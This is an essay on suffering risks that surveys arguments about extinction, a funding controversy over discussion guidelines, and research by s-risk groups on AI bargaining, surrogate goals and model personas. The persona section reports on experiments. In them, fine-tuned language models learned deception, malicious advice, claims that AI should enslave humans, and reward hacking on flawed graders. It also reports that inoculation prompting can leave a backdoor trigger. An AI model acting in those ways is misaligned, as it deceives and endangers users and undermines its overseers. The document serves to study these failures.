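Someone who is unsure about these questions might favor survival because extinction is irreversible. If humanity survives, later generations can keep thinking about ethics with better knowledge. If they conclude that preventing suffering matters most, they can decide to stay on Earth or to settle space very carefully.

However, this option is useful mainly in futures where it is least needed, because a civilization of patient, compassionate people who act on their moral conclusions would probably avoid most s-risks anyway. If 95 percent of expected suffering lies in futures where such people have lost control, their decisions could prevent at most the remaining 5 percent. They might also reach their conclusion too late, because settlers who have already spread across many star systems may be impossible to recall.

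Survival still has some option value, because descendants might discover new ways to reduce suffering or find a mistake in today's reasoning that changes its conclusions. Althaus and Gloor accept that moral uncertainty gives even people who care strongly about suffering a reason to welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options open.

### Risk aversion and extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, makes an argument that doesn't give suffering any extra moral weight. It starts with a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. At the first, she is certain to see 49 new species. At the second, she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected number, 50, but it seems rational to choose the first.

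Pettigrew allows for such choices by using a theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Ordinary expected-value reasoning weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak's theory weights it by R(the chance of doing at least that well) − R(the chance of doing better), where the function R expresses a person's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, the weights equal the probabilities. If R(x) = x^1.5, bad outcomes get extra weight, and the birdwatcher would accept a guaranteed sighting of about 35 species instead of the gamble.

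Pettigrew then gives a long happy future a one-in-a-million chance and an equally extreme miserable future a one-in-a-billion chance. With R(x) = x^1.5, the happy future has a weight of (10⁻⁶)^1.5, or 10⁻⁹, which is a thousandth of its probability. The miserable future has a weight of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, so it counts for more than the happy future despite being a thousand times less likely.

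Suppose a charity raises the probability of a long happy future by three times as much as it raises the probability of a long miserable one. Ordinary expected value favors donating. With the risk weights, the extra misery counts roughly 330 times as heavily as the extra happiness, and the donor should prefer a charity that works for a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew argues that this may hold even for donors who do not mind risk, because choices that could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious of the people affected. For example, if some climbers roped together would rather turn back than risk a serious fall, their leader should turn back, even if most of the group would go on.

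Pettigrew recognizes that many readers will take this as proof that the method is flawed. They could reject Buchak's theory, or hold that art, science and other achievements add value to the happy future beyond its pleasures, while nothing comparable makes the miserable future worse. Pettigrew finds such changes to the theory of value "a little ad hoc".

Another, simpler response is to give Pettigrew's donors a fourth option besides doing nothing, supporting survival or supporting extinction. This would be a charity that makes the miserable future less likely by as much as the extinction charity does, but replaces it with a mediocre future and leaves the chance of a happy one unchanged. Everyone should prefer it to the extinction charity, whatever their attitude to risk, because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value. Pettigrew's argument therefore supports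 reducing s-risks more strongly than causing extinction, as long as such a charity is feasible.

### Imposing risks on others

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) considers who bears a risk and who benefits from it. It seems right to drive a badly injured person to the hospital a little too fast, even though this puts pedestrians in slightly more danger, but wrong to drive the same way only to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson finds imposing a risk especially hard to justify when the possible harm is extreme, the victims have not consented, other people get the benefit, and the benefit does not relieve anything bad.

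Efforts to fill space with happy beings have all these features. The people who would suffer in a terrible future are probably not the people who would have flourished in a good one, so nobody can tell the victims that they had a fair chance of happiness. Knutsson concludes that people should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least do not increase it. Preventing great wars would qualify, as would some AI safety measures.

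The argument may also count against having children, which most people think is acceptable even though parents expose their children to the risk of terrible suffering without their consent. Knutsson suggests that declining to create someone may be less objectionable than exposing them to risk, but readers who accept ordinary parenthood will want to know why settling space differs in kind and not just in scale. They may also think that losing countless happy lives would be a disaster. Knutsson does not, and doubts that positive value exists at all, though the paper's analysis of risk does not simply assume this.

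### Why s-risk researchers oppose causing extinction

On some suffering-focused views, extinction would be better than survival, but s-risk researchers reject any attempt to cause it. Vollmer and colleagues, writing for the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and its research institute, argue that such an attempt would very likely fail or backfire and would plausibly increase suffering. They add that it would violate people's rights and thwart the plans of everyone who wants humanity to flourish. It would also turn others against the cause, cutting s-risk researchers off from donors, recruits and work on AI safety.

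People who worry about suffering have more to gain from cooperating with those who try to prevent extinction, as Tomasik had already argued. Althaus and Gloor want them to help make the future better while others work to prevent extinction. This practical compromise does not require either side to change its mind about which risk matters more.

In 2019 the two sides tried to write such a compromise down. Vollmer and colleagues worried about readers who come to believe that the future will be bad overall, that they should act alone on their own calculations, and that they should follow their ideas wherever they lead. They asked authors to:

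- avoid leaving anyone with the thought that causing extinction might be a good idea, usually by discussing practical ways to reduce s-risks and not how the future could be bad overall;
- present opposing arguments fairly, going beyond normal academic practice;
- promote compromise between people with different values;
- put vivid descriptions of suffering in context.

*Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) addressed people on the other side. Beckstead worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of effective altruism. Bostrom, Ord, and organizations including 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute endorsed the document. It asked writers to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still face vast suffering, and to say when their arguments assume that future lives will be good on average or that creating them has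 great value. It also asked them to mention ways of preventing astronomical harms if they felt comfortable doing so and had a receptive audience. Both documents condemned violence and told writers to put honesty before cooperation if the two conflicted.

Neither document was meant for the public, and Knutsson cited both in a wider complaint about secrecy and one-sidedness in effective altruism. In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million, and Beckstead was one of two people who investigated the grant. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the foundation might not have received the money without writing its guidelines. Knutsson also reports hearing that following them would make future funding likely. An EAF director asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of an accepted paper that criticized the kind of moral view Beckstead defends.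 When Knutsson asked whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its public grant page, and EAF declined to answer.

EAF later published both documents. It defended them as similar requests that each side describe its own views honestly while mentioning moral uncertainty and the other side's main arguments. It also said that balanced writing would persuade more people, that most of the feedback it had sought was favorable, and that it would revise or drop the guidelines if they worked badly.

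The documents give some support to Knutsson's charge of one-sidedness. Vollmer and colleagues asked authors to reconsider publishing work whose central ideas might encourage someone to cause extinction, and suggested circulating it privately instead. Beckstead asked for acknowledgments and caveats but did not ask anyone to hold back an argument for the value of survival. EAF could reasonably answer that pessimism about the future carries a particular danger of violence, although Knutsson points out that people can also use the promise of a vast happy future to excuse harm. There is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of its grant. The timing and Beckstead's two roles suggest it, but Knutsson's account does not establish it.

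## Whether anything done now would reduce s-risks

Giving s-risks priority makes sense only if people can do something about them. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) tries to change how AI systems bargain and what motives they develop in training. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) focuses more on values and political institutions, because it considers specific scenarios too uncertain to plan around. Skeptics doubt that anyone can tell whether a given effort would reduce suffering or add to it.

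### Surrogate goals

The best-known proposal from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) deals with threats between AIs, which could cause vast suffering if carried out. Developers would give an AI an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, so that others would threaten that goal instead of anything people care about. Caspar Oesterheld suggested the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at CLR, according to CLR's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

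In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagined a woman called Alice who fears death threats. She makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If Alice refuses to pay and the extortionist makes the sphere, it does no harm.

Suppose the target of a threat gives in with probability 0.8 and loses 4 units of value. Otherwise, the threatener carries out the threat and the target loses 10. The expected loss is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. Now suppose the threat is instead against a surrogate goal, something worthless that the target treats as equally precious. The target still gives in 80 percent of the time, but carrying out the threat destroys nothing of real value, so the expected loss falls to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The threatener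 wins the same concessions and, if both threats take the same resources to carry out, fares just as well. The surrogate goal doesn't protect the resources the target hands over, which make up the remaining loss, but it eliminates the harm from carried-out threats, which is what matters for s-risks.

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes that the target has it. But an agent with such a goal has a reason to hide it, because revealing it invites threats. Baumann suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it into an AI from the start. If the threatener remains unconvinced, the target faces the same threats as before. The surrogate goal also must not interfere with the agent's ordinary aims, so Baumann chose an object that hardly ever occurs by chance.

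Threats against the surrogate goal should also be about as rewarding to threateners as threats against the original goal. If they are less rewarding, threateners may punish the target for adopting the surrogate, and if they are more rewarding, there will be more threats. In the example above, the target would be worse off overall if the frequency of threats rose by more than 62.5 percent, since 3.2 × 1.625 = 5.2.

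This balance is hard to maintain. Platinum may become cheaper, and Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives, while a threat to make her sphere doesn't if they have chosen different surrogate goals, so the extortionist may prefer the death threat.

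In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A model with the right surrogate goal should give in equally often in both versions.

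Simply telling the models to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) worked much better. So did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the new version in a separate conversation. The separate conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. The three-step procedure also had the smallest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios about burning money in which nobody makes a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 percent for fine-tuning.

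The models tested were much weaker than today's, and they could only give in or refuse. The experiment also didn't include a threatener, so it provides no evidence that an extortionist would switch to the harmless threat. The three-step procedure depends on the model not knowing, when it responds, that the threat is harmless, which may be hard to arrange for an AI that acts independently over long periods.

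### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off than under their original strategies. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) considered players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players can agree to limit the representatives' options and change how the representatives value the outcomes. The aim is to guarantee everyone a better result without predicting how the representatives will play.

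In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory. They could hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the land as a war would. Suppose the land is worth 10, war would cost each side 3, and the stronger side would win 60 percent of the time. War is then worth 3 to the stronger side and 1 to the weaker, while the lottery is worth 6 and 4.

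However, the lottery might also make the stronger side greedier. If there were no lottery, the stronger side would accept an even split, worth 5, to avoid a war worth 3. But it prefers the lottery, worth 6, which leaves the weaker side with 4 instead of 5. The weaker side should therefore agree to a lottery only if it can be confident that the stronger side will make the same demands as it would have without one.

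DiGiovanni and colleagues studied this problem using computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program works out what would happen by default. If the result would be bad for both, each proposes a fallback, and they adopt it if the proposals match. In one example, two assistants each insist on their own principal's favorite time for a meeting, so no meeting takes place and both principals get 0. Meeting at a third time would give each principal 1, which is also what a principal would get if their assistant gave in completely.

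The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well by being willing to accept a fallback of this kind. The proof assumes, among other things, that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate, that their programs can read each other exactly, and that they commit independently. Real AIs may not meet the last two conditions.

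*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds binding payments to the method. In a version of the game of Chicken, two stubborn players each lose 9. With suitable agreements about payments and random choices, they would each lose only 2, without any change in their incentives. If the players can also trade with an outside party, such improvements exist in almost every game except those with a fixed total payoff. This greatly widens the range of conflicts the method could cover, as long as someone or something can enforce the agreements.

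In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, since everyone gains from them, but people or earlier AIs might rule them out by accident. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the surviving AI could not get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. Developers could make an exception for that situation with little downside.

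CLR is preparing to ask AI companies to keep these options open where doing so takes little effort. Besides making such exceptions, companies could include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in training data. CLR also plans to test whether models endorse hasty, irreversible commitments. Companies could easily agree to these requests, but the benefit may be small. If capable AIs would usually find these methods themselves, CLR's work makes a difference only where an early mistake would have stopped them, and DiGiovanni doesn't estimate how likely that is.

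### Malicious personas

The Center on Long-Term Risk's experimental work now focuses on personas, bundles of correlated traits that shape how a language model behaves in new situations. According to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the group used to concentrate on conflict between AIs but now also studies motives such as sadism, spite and punitiveness. If people lose control of a powerful AI, a malicious one would be much worse for them than an indifferent one.

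Taylor argued in *Measurement Research Agenda* that this sort of work matters most for AIs that do not fully share their operators' intentions. An AI that fully shared them would try to remove a malicious trait if its operator disliked it, but a cruel operator would not want it removed. Work on personas therefore offers little protection against the dictators discussed earlier.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarizes the main experiments. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On subjects unrelated to programming, some of the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or acted deceptively. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and in some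 cases it appeared in as many as 50 percent of answers. In earlier experiments, it did not occur when the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that the models learned more than a coding habit, and that they seem to have picked up the character of someone who would secretly give a user dangerous code.

Models can become misaligned even when their training data contains nothing harmful. In a 2025 study, a CLR researcher fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on statements expressing unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other subjects. The model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9 percent of the test questions on average. Further comparisons suggested that the unpopularity of the preferences was the cause. In another study, Taylor and colleagues trained models to cheat on harmless tasks, such as writing poems to please a flawed grader. After this training, GPT-4.1 wrote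 fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

These experiments make it plausible that developers could create a malicious AI by accident, but they are much weaker evidence about s-risks. A misaligned answer might express a wish for power or contain bad advice, which is not the same as wanting others to suffer. The models trained on insecure code were also inconsistent and sometimes behaved well. An AI would need a far more stable motive and enormous power to cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

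Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) have also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they leave it out when people use the model. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, but the researchers wanted the model to learn only the capitals, so they added an instruction to always speak Spanish. Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English, in capitals. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general behavior less. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that it prevented misalignment caused by cheating on tasks, as CLR noted in its 2025 review.

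Several studies in 2026 exposed weaknesses in the method and tried to fix them:

- A model may learn to show a trait only when it sees the training instruction. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next helps to preserve good traits, but it also brings back some of the bad ones.
- Using one instruction throughout training leaves a backdoor, so similar instructions can still bring out the bad trait. Developers can reduce this by training on some examples they are confident are safe, with ordinary instructions. It was enough for 5 percent of the examples to be safe if they were repeated until they filled a quarter of the training.
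- Researchers can replace the instruction with a small add-on that gives the model the bad trait during training, and then discard it. This can suppress traits that no instruction reliably brings out. Across nine setups, however, versions that preserved more of the good traits generally suppressed the bad ones less well.

Developers can use these techniques today, and they may make ordinary AI systems safer whether or not s-risks are likely. It is much less clear that they would work on an AI powerful enough to cause an s-risk. In a 2025 post, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk called their approach "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble current ones. Future AIs may have personas unlike any human character. Intensive training might also produce some traits regardless of a model's starting persona, because those traits help with almost any task.

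### Values, institutions and later generations

CRS is less willing to base its work on particular AI scenarios. In a 2019 essay, Baumann borrowed the idea of risk factors from medicine. Doctors can prevent heart attacks by discouraging smoking, even though they cannot predict who will have one. Similarly, people might reduce many s-risks at once by working on the conditions that make them more likely. Baumann's factors include advanced technology, too little effort to prevent s-risks, weak security and law enforcement, and polarization between groups with very different values. Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) recommends moral advocacy, better politics and building a movement that can act when the dangers are clearer.

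DiGiovanni explains in the guide to s-risks how political reform could reduce them. Where compromise is common, even a minority who care about animals or digital minds may be able to win protections for them. International cooperation could slow technological races, and stable democracies may keep cruel people out of power. Later generations will also know more about which s-risks are approaching but will have less time to prepare, so leaving them knowledge, trained researchers and norms of cooperation may help.

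In 2018, Vinding, of CRS, published a critique of the view that altruists should give AI priority. Vinding doubted that a single AI system would suddenly outstrip the rest of civilization. If many companies and governments develop AI over a long period, society's values and institutions may affect the outcome more than the design of any one system. AI has advanced very quickly since then, which makes it harder to justify neglecting it. But several companies have stayed fairly close to one another in AI capabilities, as Vinding's view would suggest.

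Working on values and institutions avoids relying on one forecast, but institutions change slowly, so reforms may come too late if AI fixes the course of the future within a few decades. Many people already try to reduce polarization for other reasons, and a charity as small as CRS can add little. Moral campaigns can also provoke opposition. If campaigns for suffering-focused ethics and campaigns for other views cancel each other out, both sides waste their money. DiGiovanni therefore favors encouraging kinds of moral reflection that people with different values would welcome.

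### How good intentions could backfire

Work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, might reduce s-risks from uncontrolled AI, but it would also help a cruel ruler who controlled a powerful AI. Partial success could produce a near miss. Even an AI that faithfully served ordinary human wishes might spread life through space without preventing the suffering in it. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks.

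In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018), Gloor argued that alignment is probably good even by the standards of people who care mainly about preventing suffering, especially if researchers take precautions against the worst failures. If an uncontrolled AI colonized space, nobody would be left to make it care about suffering. This is a good reason to prefer a fully aligned AI to an uncontrolled one, but a weaker reason to support every small improvement in alignment, because a small improvement might turn a complete failure into a near miss, which could cause more suffering.

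Encouraging people to care about more kinds of beings could backfire too. People who value the lives of animals or digital minds may want to create more of them, and some of those lives could be miserable. If developers try to train an AI to care about all these beings but get its values slightly wrong, this near miss could have many more victims.

Even safe Pareto improvements could do harm. An AI that expects to settle disputes safely might demand 60 percent of a resource instead of half. If it then meets an AI that refuses to use the same safeguards, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. CLR researchers are still working out how to prevent this.

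### Cluelessness

Some critics think these examples are part of a deeper problem called cluelessness, which means being unable to tell, even roughly, whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues developed one response in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025). All four authors have worked at CLR.

Their argument uses imprecise probabilities, meaning a range of reasonable probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a donation would spare 100 hens from cages. Depending on which reasonable probabilities the donor uses, its expected effect on later beings ranges from helping a million to harming a million. The net total then ranges from 1,000,100 beings helped to 999,900 harmed, so the donor cannot say whether the donation is good. Bracketing means setting aside the beings about whom the donor is clueless and deciding based on the rest. The donation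 is then clearly good because it helps the hens.

The paper concludes that bracketing favors helping beings in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. If this is right, many people worried about suffering should fund work on factory farming instead of s-risks.

Bracketing can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. A version for series of choices stops people from repeatedly paying to trade around this circle. One of the two forms of bracketing can also fail to favor an option that does better however things turn out. Bracketing gives a clear answer only by leaving out most of those a decision might affect, and longtermists can object that later beings don't matter less just because it is hard to predict what will happen to them.

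The main reply on behalf of s-risk research is that people don't have to predict the whole future. DiGiovanni's guide points out that the world may soon enter a state that lasts for a very long time, for example if a powerful AI prevents any change to its goals. People would then only need to foresee which lasting state an action makes more likely, and which of those states is more prone to s-risks.

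This shortens the forecast, but people may still be unable to tell whether an action helps or harms. Suppose a project would make a malicious AI takeover one percentage point less likely if it worked and one point more likely if it backfired. If the project has a 60 percent chance of working, it reduces the risk by 0.2 points on average. But if any chance from 45 to 65 percent seems reasonable, the average effect could range from a 0.1-point increase to a 0.3-point reduction, and the donor is clueless again. The reply is therefore most convincing for narrow projects whose immediate effects researchers can measure, such as inoculation prompting, though they still have to assume the results will carry over to much more powerful AIs.

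The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has a separate line of research on the danger that its work could backfire. It has developed ways to judge whether its projects would reduce s-risks or make things worse, and it hopes to identify the conditions under which it could safely put its work on personas and bargaining into practice. Much of this research is not public, so outsiders cannot check how well it addresses the skeptics' objections.
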